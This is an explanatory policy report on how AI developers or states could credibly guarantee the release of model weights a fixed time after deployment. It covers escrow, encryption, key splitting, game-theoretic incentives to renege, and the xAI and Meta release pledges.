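# Commitment devices for guaranteeing delayed release of AI model weights

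## What is a guaranteed delayed release, and why is a promise not enough?

In a guaranteed delayed release, an AI developer or a state hands over the weights of each of its AI models a fixed time after first using the model, whether or not it still wants to by then. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model and alter it. The sharer is the party that has promised the release. The recipient is the party that is to get the weights, which could be a rival state, a group of states or the public. The lag is the fixed time between first use and release.

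Hardly anyone has written specifically about guaranteeing the delayed release of model weights. There is much work on publishing weights and on securing them, and more on escrow, timed encryption and arms control in other settings. Most of the evidence on whether such a guarantee could hold therefore comes from analogies with related work, and some steps in the argument rest only on reasoning or arithmetic.

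### Weights and who gets them

Leading developers mostly keep their weights closed, which means the files stay on the company's servers and customers send requests through an interface. An open-weight model, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places gated and researcher-only access between closed and open weights. Release to a chosen recipient also fits there, because the sharer hands over the files but only to one named party.

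The files are large but manageable. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and says that two desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold all of it. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 816 gigabytes, so a year of monthly models that size would fit on a shelf of ordinary disks.

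*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) names the staged rollout of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as the standard case of delay as a policy tool. The US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered making staged release compulsory. Under the option in its *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, access would widen step by step while the developer studied the effects. One commenter whom NTIA quotes wanted developers to hold the weights back until they had enough confidence in their risk management. Under staged release, somebody decides at each step whether to continue. A guaranteed release takes this decision away from the sharer, which matters because nobody can undo a release. Once the weights are out, AISI notes, users can strip the safeguards, copy the files and run them where no one can monitor them.

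One reason to guarantee a delayed release is to reassure a rival. A state that fears falling hopelessly behind might tolerate a competitor's lead if it knew that the lead could never exceed a year. This is an inference about how states might reason, and no one has tested it on AI. The other reason is to widen access. People who hold the weights can keep their data on their own systems, adapt the model, and build on something the provider cannot withdraw. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has also argued that concentrating AI in a few companies is dangerous, according to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*.

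Opponents of releasing weights worry about lost revenue and misuse. Closed developers sell access to their models, so publishing the weights gives the product away. On misuse, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 report that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A delay partly addresses this worry because defenders can use the closed model to prepare before everyone has the open one.

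### A model a month, owed after a year

Suppose a sharer deploys a new model on the first of every month, starting in January 2027, and owes each one to the recipient twelve months later. The recipient gets nothing until 1 January 2028, when the first model falls due and the sharer deploys its thirteenth. From then on, the sharer always owes its twelve newest models. If it reneges (breaks the promise, openly or covertly), it keeps those twelve to itself. Whether it would want to renege depends on what a year's lead is worth at that moment, which researchers try to work out with formal models of reneging.

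Elon Musk made a promise on almost this timetable. In August 2025 his company xAI published the weights of an older model, Grok 2.5, and Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes him as saying that Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months". xAI had unveiled Grok 3 in February 2025, so its weights would have come out about a year after the model did. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that Musk repeated the pledge when it came due. According to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, the model was still closed a year after he first made the pledge. That page relays a Reddit discussion, which is thin evidence, and xAI may have released the model since. If the account is correct, the people waiting for Grok 3 had no way to enforce the pledge.

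Meta did better, promising the weights of its model Muse Spark on 10 August 2026 and publishing them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. The Indian Express' *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play* dates the closed original to April, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the released version as 1.2. By October Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it keeps closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology. Meta kept its promise, but it chose the date, wrote the licence, judged the model's safety against its own framework, and could have cancelled the release at any point before the upload.

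That is the general position in late 2026. American open releases are voluntary and one-off, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which proposes trading scheduled releases for antitrust relief. The leading laboratories do not release the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, the training of a smaller model to replicate a stronger one. Even so, more companies are volunteering. In early December, UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, citing CNBC, reported Amazon's first open-weight model.

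A sharer can strengthen a bare promise by attaching a penalty for breaking it. It might post collateral, something of value that it loses if it defaults, or sign a contract with damages or a treaty with sanctions. The penalty discourages the sharer from breaking its promise but does not prevent it from doing so. In the running example, the sharer still decides every month whether to send the file, and if it values its lead more than avoiding the penalty, it will accept the penalty and keep the weights.

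The stronger sort of commitment device removes the choice, because the release goes ahead without any further act by the sharer. Four designs recur:

- In escrow, a third party takes custody of the weights and must hand them over when stated conditions are met.
- Time-lock encryption scrambles the weights so that the recipient can read them only after a set time.
- An event trigger is a clause in a treaty or contract that starts the release on a date or when a defined event occurs.
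- A dead-man arrangement releases the weights when an expected signal or deposit fails to arrive.

Several of these rely on ideas from cryptography. Encryption uses a key, which is a short secret number, to turn a file into unreadable data called ciphertext. Anyone with the key can turn the ciphertext back into the file, and without the key the ciphertext is useless. This suits a delayed release, because the sharer can hand over the ciphertext on the day of deployment and the key a year later. During that year, someone has to guard only a line of text instead of hundreds of gigabytes.

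A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and if the method is sound, nobody can in practice construct a different file with that hash. A sharer that publishes the hash of its January model therefore commits to one particular file. A year later, the recipient can check that the file it receives matches the hash, but a match does not show whether the file was ever a good model.

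The closest published proposal for encrypting weights in this way has the opposite aim of preventing unapproved releases. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body grants the key only after it has approved a release. The body could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators, and the design can require several parties to authorise a release jointly. The same mechanism could support a guaranteed release if key-holders had to hand over the key on the due date, though this is an inference from the proposal. A key-holder's failure to act, which is safe under model locking, would then break the guarantee.

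### Where a sharer can renege

A sharer that wants to break its promise has four opportunities to do so between deployment and the recipient's first use of the model: deposit, custody, release, and the usefulness of what arrives. This list comes from going through the steps of the running example, not from a study of broken promises.

Deposit means placing the weights, or an encrypted copy, beyond the sharer's sole control. The sharer can renege at this stage by skipping a month's deposit. Less obviously, it can deposit a weaker version of the model it really uses, or random data, which looks just like ciphertext to anyone without the key. It can also keep a model secret altogether. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, observes that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their most capable models internally for months before the public sees them. If the twelve months run from first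 use, the recipient needs some way of knowing when that was, but if they run from public launch, the sharer can lengthen the lag by launching late.

During the year of custody that follows, the sharer may try to get the deposit back or have it destroyed. A company could bribe or sue the custodian. A state could also change the law that binds a custodian in its territory, or raid the building. In the running example, twelve deposits are outstanding, so one successful raid would capture a full year of models.

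When the due date arrives, the sharer can try to block the release. It might dispute that the trigger has occurred, ask a court to halt the transfer, or interfere with the signal that starts it. A legitimate stop clause, which lets someone delay or cancel a release on safety grounds, gives the sharer a respectable pretext for blocking it.

People most easily overlook the risk that the right file arrives on time but is of little use. A model prepared for release can differ from the product customers use. Meta, for example, gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public. A sharer acting in bad faith could instead alter a model to make it less capable, and a hash taken after the alteration would still match. An agreement would therefore have to specify which version the sharer owes. Licences can also restrict what recipients do with the weights, as Grok 2.5's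 terms did by limiting commercial derivatives. Even without such restrictions, a recipient can make little use of the weights if it lacks enough chips or the software to run them efficiently. The simplest way to make a release useless is to agree to a delay so long that the recipient has caught up by itself.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the gap in months, by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches and comparing their release dates. AISI did this for hacking skills in mid-2026, using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by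 its measure the gap was shrinking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but rated it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The gap looks smaller across skills in general. Epoch AI puts it at an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests; its October 2025 estimate was about three. These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train towards, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also notes that the gap could be overstated, since outside hosting services may run the open models badly.

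For a rival state, the relevant gap is between countries. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch figure that Chinese models trail American ones by an average of about seven months. Its author personally adds two months because American companies use their models before launching them. The author also estimates that Chinese laboratories would trail by 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from American work through channels such as distillation, cheaper second-hand training data and leaks.

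Let *g* be the number of months the recipient would be behind without the release, and *L* the release lag in months. With the guarantee in force, the recipient is behind by the smaller of *g* and *L*. The release therefore improves its position by *g* − *L* months if *g* is greater than *L*, and otherwise by nothing. The last two columns below apply this to a twelve-month lag and, for contrast, a three-month one.

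| Who trails whom | Unaided gap (months) | Estimate from | Gain, 12-month lag | Gain, 3-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, all skills | 4 | Epoch AI | 0 | 1 |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 | AISI | 0 | 1–4 |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI | 0 | 3–4 |
| Chinese behind American, counting internal use | about 9 | ChinaTalk | 0 | about 6 |
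| Chinese behind American, without learning from US work | 13–14 | ChinaTalk | 1–2 | 10–11 |

This arithmetic is rough because it treats capability as a single scale. Most of the estimated gaps also start at public launch, while the lag starts at first use, so a fair comparison would add a month or two to the gaps. A release after twelve months would still give today's followers very little. A Chinese laboratory nine months behind would receive each model about three months after building its equal. A country with no laboratory would be in much the same position, because it could download the best open-weight model.

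A twelve-month guarantee would then serve mainly as insurance against the gap widening, which could happen. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026. American companies are also trying to make their models harder to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has reported early evidence that its new safeguards cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, the followers' own models could fall more than twelve months behind, and the sharer would then be giving up something the recipient could not get by waiting.

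## When does the sharer gain by breaking the schedule?

If followers trail by less than a year, a twelve-month schedule takes away almost none of the sharer's lead, so the sharer has little reason to renege. If a rival would otherwise trail by 20 months, the same schedule shortens that lead by roughly eight months. The schedule is therefore easiest to keep when it is least valuable to the recipient. This conclusion considers only the size of the gap.

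### The condition for reneging

A sharer gains by breaking the schedule when

*W* > *P* + *C*

*W*, the gain from withholding, is how much more the sharer gains by keeping back models it owes than by releasing them on time. For a company, this is mostly the sales it would lose to people running the released model themselves. A state must also consider what a rival's military could do with the model. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) models two countries that choose between arms and production when neither can fully protect what it produces. In that setting, the leader might refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology.

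*P* is the expected penalty, which equals the collateral, damages or sanctions multiplied by the chance that someone can impose them. *C* is the value of continued cooperation, which covers whatever the recipient does in return for the releases and would stop doing after a breach, such as paying fees, opening its market or limiting its own weapons.

All three are in today's money. Later benefits count for less because the sharer is impatient and the arrangement might end before they arrive. A discount factor of 0.95 a month means a dollar due next month is worth 95 cents now. The inequality adapts a standard test from repeated game theory. No one appears to have estimated its terms for model weights.

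In this invented example, a company would earn $300 million by withholding the model. It has posted $400 million of collateral but thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone could collect it, so *P* is $200 million. The recipient's cooperation brings in $10 million a month starting next month, which is worth $190 million at a discount factor of 0.95 (10 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05). Reneging would cost the company $390 million and earn it $300 million, so it releases the model. The table changes one assumption at a time.

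| Invented case, $ million | *W* | *P* | *C* | What the sharer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 300 | 200 | 190 | Releases |
| The sharer makes a breakthrough | 1,000 | 200 | 190 | Reneges |
| Cooperation may soon end anyway (discount factor 0.8) | 300 | 200 | 40 | Reneges |
| The recipient takes a year to notice the breach | 300 | 108 | 103 | Reneges |

The company would have to post more than $1.6 billion in collateral before the breakthrough to be held to its promise afterward. In the bottom row, the sharer hands over a secretly weakened model and the recipient takes twelve months to find out. The sharer faces the same losses, but because they come a year later, they matter only 54 percent as much to it.

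*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar effect of delay in a model of two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. If new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment, a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A longer hidden period therefore makes it harder for the two firms to keep going slowly. The paper is about the pace of development, but the same reasoning applies to a sharer that uses its best models internally for months before anyone outside knows about them.

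### A bargain that enforces itself

The inequality does not specify where *C* comes from. Stafford and Trager (2022) offer one answer in *The IAEA Solution*, the closest formal study of a leader that keeps sharing with a rival. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because their precedent is the bargain in which nuclear powers shared civilian technology with states that gave up nuclear weapons. They marked the draft as preliminary, so its exact thresholds deserve less weight than its logic. The abstract on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website gives the same main results without the numbers.

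In the model, two states each hold a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the leader has more. Each period runs as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with a certain probability, 0.4 in the main example. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. Each discovery that extends the frontier has a chance, 0.1 in the example, of being decisive. A decisive discovery produces "transformative AI" and ends the race.
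4. The state with more knowledge decides how many units to give the other.

In the example, each state gets 0.45 a period from a unit that both know, while the leader gets 0.9 from a unit that only it knows. After the race, the winner gets 1 every period and the loser gets −4. Both states use a discount factor of 0.95 per period.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader skips a transfer or the laggard does any research, both return to non-cooperative play for good, which in the example means an open race. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. Under the pact, the leader is certain to win and has fewer accidents, while the laggard accumulates knowledge without paying for research.

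With these numbers, the pact holds only if the leader is exactly two units ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard is likely enough to overtake that it prefers to race. At a gap of three or more, the leader expects to win anyway and stops sharing.

In the example, the leader earns an extra 0.45 a period by keeping one unit to itself. That is worth at most about 8.6 in present value, and less if the laggard soon discovers the unit independently. The difference between winning and losing the race is 5 a period, or about 95 in value when the race ends. A leader that is only slightly ahead therefore has reason to give up the 8.6 to avoid a real chance of losing the 95.

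Stafford and Trager then reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1. Whatever the gap between them, the laggard now accepts the pact, but the leader defects because the threat of a race no longer deters it. A larger penalty can therefore make sharing easier, as long as the laggard is close enough to threaten the leader.

The model may also explain why a leader would share technology instead of paying its rival to stay out. If the leader only pays, it keeps every discovery and the gap grows until the laggard would no longer race even without the money. At that point the leader would stop paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing earlier, the leader foresees that and stops paying earlier still, and the two never reach a deal. Sharing avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to race. However, Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only payments work.

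A release schedule differs from this pact in ways that mostly make it weaker. Most importantly, the pact requires the laggard to stop its own research, and a bare schedule does not. A recipient that never stopped its research cannot threaten to resume it, and the sharer loses its main reason for sharing. The recipient would need to offer something else, or the agreement would need to restrict the recipient's research. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement could still let the laggard work in related areas, as long as this did not bring it too close to the decisive technology.

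A recipient can also run and alter a model from its weights without learning how to train the next one, so regular releases may do less to keep the recipient close behind the sharer than the parties to the pact assume.

A lag fixed in months does not fix the capability gap either. The model does not specify the length of a period. If a period were one month, a twelve-month lag would contain about five discoveries (12 × 0.4), well beyond the point at which the leader in the example defects. If it were three months, the lag would contain fewer than two. Faster progress would widen the gap under any schedule set in months, so a lag that the sharer accepts today could later give it a lead so safe that it would rather keep it than share.

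In an extension of the model that is closer to a schedule, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader must share one unit at a fixed interval, however much it has discovered. Stafford and Trager find that this can also work if discoveries are neither too likely nor too unlikely, their benefits are moderate, and each has only a small chance of being decisive. But if the leader has found nothing new for a while, it may have nothing left to share on the due date, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating. A sharer that owes a model every month could face the same suspicion after a failed training run. It avoids this problem if it owes only the models it has used, but then the recipient has to know which models those are.

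### The last discovery

Even when the pact works, the leader skips the final transfer, which would be due when it makes the decisive discovery. The game is then over, so the laggard can no longer punish the leader by racing. *C* has fallen to zero and the pact never had a penalty, so any gain from withholding is enough reason to withhold. The laggard knows this from the start and accepts it because the earlier transfers are still worth having.

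A guaranteed release is supposed to cover that model too. In the running example, suppose the sharer deploys a decisive model on 1 June 2029 and has a year to use it before its release is due. If the model is as powerful as the recipient fears, the recipient may by then be unable to retaliate if the sharer withholds it. The sharer may also withhold the older models it still owes, since it no longer needs anything the recipient was giving in return.

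The prospect of a last round does not destroy the pact in earlier rounds, because nobody knows when the last round will come. In the example, the leader makes an average of ten discoveries over about 25 periods before the race ends. If both sides knew which discovery was the last, the laggard would have nothing to gain from keeping the pact just before it, so the leader would have no reason to make the transfer before that, and so on back to the start.

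*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reproduces this unravelling with language models as the players. In each round, the models could attack or do nothing, and one attack ended the game. When the experimenters made the number of rounds finite, every observed game ended in conflict. This result is weak evidence about governments, since the models may have learned the textbook argument from their training data.

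The sharer could also start withholding before the last discovery. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) study firms that can disclose or conceal the breakthroughs they make on the way to an innovation. They find that very large rewards for winning can discourage disclosure. This seems to contradict Stafford and Trager, who find that high stakes can help sharing. The results probably differ because in Stafford and Trager's model the laggard leaves the race in return for what it receives. A release schedule alone doesn't include that exchange, so Kim and Poggi's finding probably applies to it better.

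A schedule that reliably covered the decisive model would also reduce the incentive to deploy first, because the prize would be shared. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds this effect in a model of the race to human-level AI. It also finds that verification slows the race during development but creates instability in the final "breakout" stage. If this also holds for sharing weights, monthly inspections could work well for years and then fail when one side saw that it was close to winning.

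The sharer therefore has to give up control of each model before learning how valuable it is. Depositing the weights on the day of deployment is better than promising to send them a year later, but it may still be too late, because the sharer could recognise a decisive model during internal testing and hide it.

### Which costs still bind a sharer that has won?

Stafford and Trager's leader shares because the laggard can still hurt it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a state that may no longer face such a threat. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The fear is that AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way through every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage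 may be impossible, but an adversary that expected one might attack first. Their argument concerns restraint in using AI, but it applies by analogy to releasing weights, since in both cases a state promises to give up something that it may later want much more.

One difficulty is the power-shift problem, in which a cost that deters a state today may no longer deter it once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Collateral of $400 million could become trivial to a company whose revenue had grown a hundredfold. Foreign disapproval also matters less to a state that no longer needs other countries. A release schedule has this problem because the sharer agrees to the penalty years before it develops the model it will be most tempted to withhold.

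In the type-shift problem, the state's intentions change, either because new people take office or because the same people want different things once they could achieve dominance. In Patell and Guest's formal version, an adversary compares the cost of attacking first, *c*, with the loss it would suffer if the state broke its promise, *V*. It trusts the promise only if the probability that the state's intentions will change is no greater than *c*/*V*.

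The same formula can describe a recipient choosing between relying on the schedule and paying for a crash programme of its own. Suppose, using invented figures, that the programme would cost a tenth of what the recipient would lose if the sharer reneged. The recipient should then rely on the schedule only if the chance of reneging is at most 10 percent. If the chance were 5 percent each year, the total over three years would exceed 14 percent, even if the present government were sincere.

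Patell and Guest sort the possible remedies by when the state pays and whether it can avoid paying. The examples in the table apply these categories to a release schedule and do not come from Patell and Guest.

| Remedy | When the sharer pays | Effect on the later choice | Example for a release schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | None | Building a secure handover site |
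| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | None | Yearly fees for running the site |
| Tied hands | Only if it reneges | Deters if the cost is large enough | A public promise, or contract damages |
| Reducible cost | Now, with money back if it complies | Deters if the cost is large enough | Refundable collateral |
| Foreclosure guarantee | No payment needed | Removes the option | Ciphertext with the recipient, key beyond the sharer's control |

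Sunk and installment costs are the weakest because the sharer bears them whether or not it keeps its word. Patell and Guest show that they also fail to reveal good intentions, because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being left alone until it is powerful. It will therefore accept at least as high a cost to look harmless, and any cost high enough to deter it would also deter the restrained state. By analogy, a sharer that planned to keep its first decisive model might still build the handover site, because it would benefit from the recipient's cooperation in the meantime.

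Tied hands do change the later choice. In the basic version of their model, an aggressive state keeps its promise if and only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. This is the reneging inequality with *C* set to zero, because a dominant state no longer needs anyone's cooperation. A penalty that large works even though aggressive and restrained states both accept it, so the other side doesn't need to know which kind it faces.

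The usual penalty for breaking a commitment like this is a loss of reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that it would be large enough to deter a leader, because American voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

With reducible costs, the state hands over something valuable, such as assets in escrow, and gets it back if it keeps to the schedule. This doesn't depend on voters being angry about a breach, but what the state hands over must still be worth more than it would gain by breaking the schedule, so the power-shift problem remains.

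*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to build superhuman AI, is more pessimistic about every kind of penalty. It argues that a public statement is a relatively weak commitment device, and that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. If that is right, raising *P* will never be enough in that case, and only taking the decision away from the sharer can work.

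Foreclosure guarantees do that, but they are very hard to build for restraint. Developers would have to make AI systems that could not or would not help with an attack, even if ordered to, and that never helped build a successor without the same limits. Adversaries would then have to satisfy themselves that no other systems existed in secret.

Releasing weights looks easier than restraint in one respect, because restraint has to hold every day, while a release is complete once the recipient has a working copy, and no later change in power or intentions can undo it. Secrecy and successor models remain problems, however. Irreversibly releasing January's model does not guarantee the release of February's, and the recipient still has to know that February's model exists.

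States may also be unwilling to bind themselves. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept their more drastic mechanisms today, because these would severely limit its sovereignty. A state that believed its survival depended on its lead would presumably also refuse to make the release of its weights irrevocable. The best time to agree would be early, while the lead still seemed modest and neither side knew who would make the breakthrough.

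### When reputation might be enough

Much of this pessimism depends on one side expecting to win everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call a race more decisive when a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory more. In a less decisive race, a few extra months' lead is worth less, so *W* is smaller and an ordinary business or diplomatic relationship might outweigh it.

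*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) uses the folk theorem of repeated games to explain how repeated dealing can sustain cooperation under certain conditions, because each side can punish a breach by refusing to cooperate later. A monthly schedule seems well suited to this because it divides a large promise into small deliveries, each with an obvious due date.

Suppose the collateral in the invented example disappears and only the $10 million a month of cooperation is left. The sharer then keeps the schedule if its monthly discount factor is at least 300 ÷ 310, or about 0.97, which means valuing a dollar due in a year at about 67 cents or more. The 0.95 used earlier implies 54 cents, which is impatient for an established company, so reputation could plausibly be enough in the starting case. After the breakthrough, the sharer would have to value a dollar due in a year at 89 cents or more,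 and few companies in a fast-moving industry could be that sure the relationship would last.

Patell and Guest are also more hopeful when they relax their assumptions. Adversaries may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would abuse that advantage. They may also expect to catch up. A promise then only has to reduce their fear enough to make an attack unattractive, and it doesn't have to hold forever.

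Fudenberg and Koh give another reason for optimism, though it applies poorly to sharing weights. In their model, self-interested firms can hold each other to a safe pace without government help if the risk of a shared disaster is high enough. When the risk is low, the firms race, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. Fear of disaster gives a leader a reason to slow down, but may also give it a reason to keep dangerous weights to itself.

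*The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that AI development fails to meet the folk theorem's conditions, so cooperation cannot last even when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. That seems too sweeping for routine releases. A sharer and recipient that traded regularly, could see each other's models and expected to keep trading would have much of what the theorem requires. The argument is stronger for secret models and for breakthroughs that might end the relationship.

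xAI's promise to release Grok 3 is a small real-world test, and it should have been an easy case for reputation. TechBriefly describes a pattern of xAI publishing older models once their successors were stable, and *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* adds that xAI released Grok 1 in March 2024 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. xAI therefore had a record to protect. Alomar (2025), in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*, reported the new promise in the international press, so breaking it would be public. By the due date the model was a year old and can hardly have offered a decisive advantage. The evidence that xAI missed the deadline is thin, but if it is right, a small *W* was not enough to secure the release.

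The public held no collateral and had little it could withdraw from xAI, so *P* and *C* were both close to zero. Even the trouble of preparing the files might have outweighed them, which would make delay worthwhile under the inequality. Disorganisation would explain the delay equally well.

Meta kept its promise on Muse Spark, but it had little reason to break it because it had a stronger closed model to sell. A better test would involve a sharer that had a strong reason to renege and faced a recipient able to punish it. Neither company was in that position.

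## Can a third party hold the weights?

Neither xAI nor Meta gave up control of its weights before the release date. The simplest way for a sharer to do so is weight escrow, depositing each model with a custodian on the day of first use. A sharer can break a bare promise by doing nothing, but to back out of escrow it has to stop the custodian from delivering the weights. How hard that is depends mostly on the custodian.

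### From agreement to delivery

Companies can already buy a commercial version of this. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?*, a page from a firm that sells the service, describes an AI supplier depositing its weights, training data and settings with a neutral agent, who passes them to a customer if the supplier fails. Adapted to the running example, the steps would be:

1. **Agreement.** The sharer, the recipient and the custodian settle which models count, which files make up a deposit, when the lag starts and what the custodian must do when it ends.
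2. **Deposit.** On 1 January 2027, the sharer sends the custodian the weights of its new model, along with the software and settings needed to run it, and publishes the hash.
3. **Testing.** The custodian loads the model and checks that it works.
4. **Storage.** The custodian keeps encrypted copies in several places for twelve months.
5. **Release instruction.** On 1 January 2028, a person or a program orders the release.
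6. **Delivery.** The recipient gets the files, compares them with the hash and runs the model.

Testing matters because a deposit can turn out to be incomplete or out of date when a customer needs it. This is the usual complaint about source-code escrow, the older service on which AI escrow is modelled. In source-code escrow, a software supplier leaves the human-readable text of its program with an agent in case the supplier goes out of business.

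Codekeeper sells three levels of testing to prevent this. The cheapest is an automated scan for missing or damaged files, and at the top level engineers try to rebuild and run the whole system from the deposit alone. Codekeeper says source code that passes a file check will probably work, but an AI deposit that passes may still fail because the weights are incomplete or some part depends on an outside service. Codekeeper has a reason to stress this danger because it sells the tests, and its sales page doesn't show how often deposits fail. A trial rebuild would catch a careless sharer, but it is harder to catch one that deposits a convincing fake.

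Codekeeper also updates its deposits automatically every day, because manual deposits soon go out of date. A monthly schedule has a milder form of this problem. If the sharer improves its January model in March, the agreement has to specify whether the sharer owes the improved version too. Otherwise the recipient could wait a year for a model that customers used for only a few weeks.

Delayed release differs from commercial escrow mainly in what should trigger the release. Codekeeper's customer has to request the deposit, and the agent then notifies the supplier and allows time for a dispute. Typical grounds for release are bankruptcy, the end of the supplier's operations or a failure to maintain the system, and in most of these cases the supplier is too weak or too indifferent to contest the release much. In a delayed release, the sharer may be richer than ever on the due date and have strong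 reason to object. A dispute window would give it twelve chances a year to delay a delivery. The custodian should therefore release the weights on the due date, without waiting for a request from the recipient or an answer from the sharer.

The recipient also needs wider rights than a commercial customer, who may use the deposit only to keep its own system running. If a state or the public wants to alter the model and build on it, the agreement would need to grant those rights from the start.

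### Holding collateral instead

With weight escrow, the recipient gets the model even if the sharer changes its mind. A custodian could hold collateral instead, but that only penalizes the sharer for breaking the promise, so the recipient may get money rather than the model.

Patell and Guest find three difficulties with using collateral to back an American promise of restraint, and all three would also affect a promise to release weights.

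One question is when to return the collateral. If the custodian returns it on a fixed date, the state can wait for its refund and break the promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the state can leave indefinitely and still use. Their best candidate is AI chips. The United States could house a large number of them in a jurisdiction it has little control over and use them remotely to train and run models. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. They note a similar idea in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which proposes, among other things, a data centre that both sides have verified. Another option is to delay the refund until long after the state has reached some agreed level of AI, which would give its adversaries a limited period of safety to negotiate or catch up.

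The size of the deposit is also hard to set. A deposit large enough to deter an aggressive state may be politically impossible, and the power-shift problem could later make it too small. Patell and Guest speculate that the state could deposit things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, or add to the deposit as its economy grows. Chips may partly help here too, because they become more valuable as AI becomes more useful, at least until better chips replace them.

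Finally, a state powerful enough to break its promise may be powerful enough to take its collateral back by force. The custodian could threaten to destroy the collateral as soon as it noticed an attack on the adversary. The state would then have to strike the adversary and the custodian at the same time, which is harder than striking either alone.

Weight escrow avoids the first two difficulties. The custodian never returns the deposit, and because the deposit is what the sharer owes, its value rises with the temptation to renege. However, force becomes a worse problem, because the sharer keeps its own copy of the weights and only has to destroy the deposit, not steal it. A custodian that destroyed the weights when attacked would therefore be helping the attacker. It would need copies in places the sharer could not reach, or an arrangement to release the weights earlier if it were attacked.

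Weight escrow doesn't help if the sharer never deposits the model, but a sharer who has posted collateral can lose it for missing a deposit. An agreement could sensibly use both, with collateral to make the sharer deposit each month's model and escrow to deliver it a year later.

### Splitting the key among several holders

If only one custodian holds the weights, a sharer who wants to block the release has only one party to target. Encryption makes it possible to use several custodians, because once the recipient has the ciphertext, the sharer gains nothing by destroying a custodian's files and has to target the key instead.

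A threshold scheme divides the key among *n* holders so that any *m* of them can rebuild it and fewer cannot. The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose that *m* is 2 and the key is the number 7. The sharer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 3 at each step. The first holder gets the height of the line after one step, which is 10, and the next two get 13 and 16. Any two of them can redraw the line, follow it back to the axis and read off 7. One holder alone has a single point, and lines through that point can cross the axis at any number. If *m* is 5, the sharer uses a curve that takes five points to determine. Real systems apply the same principle with enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

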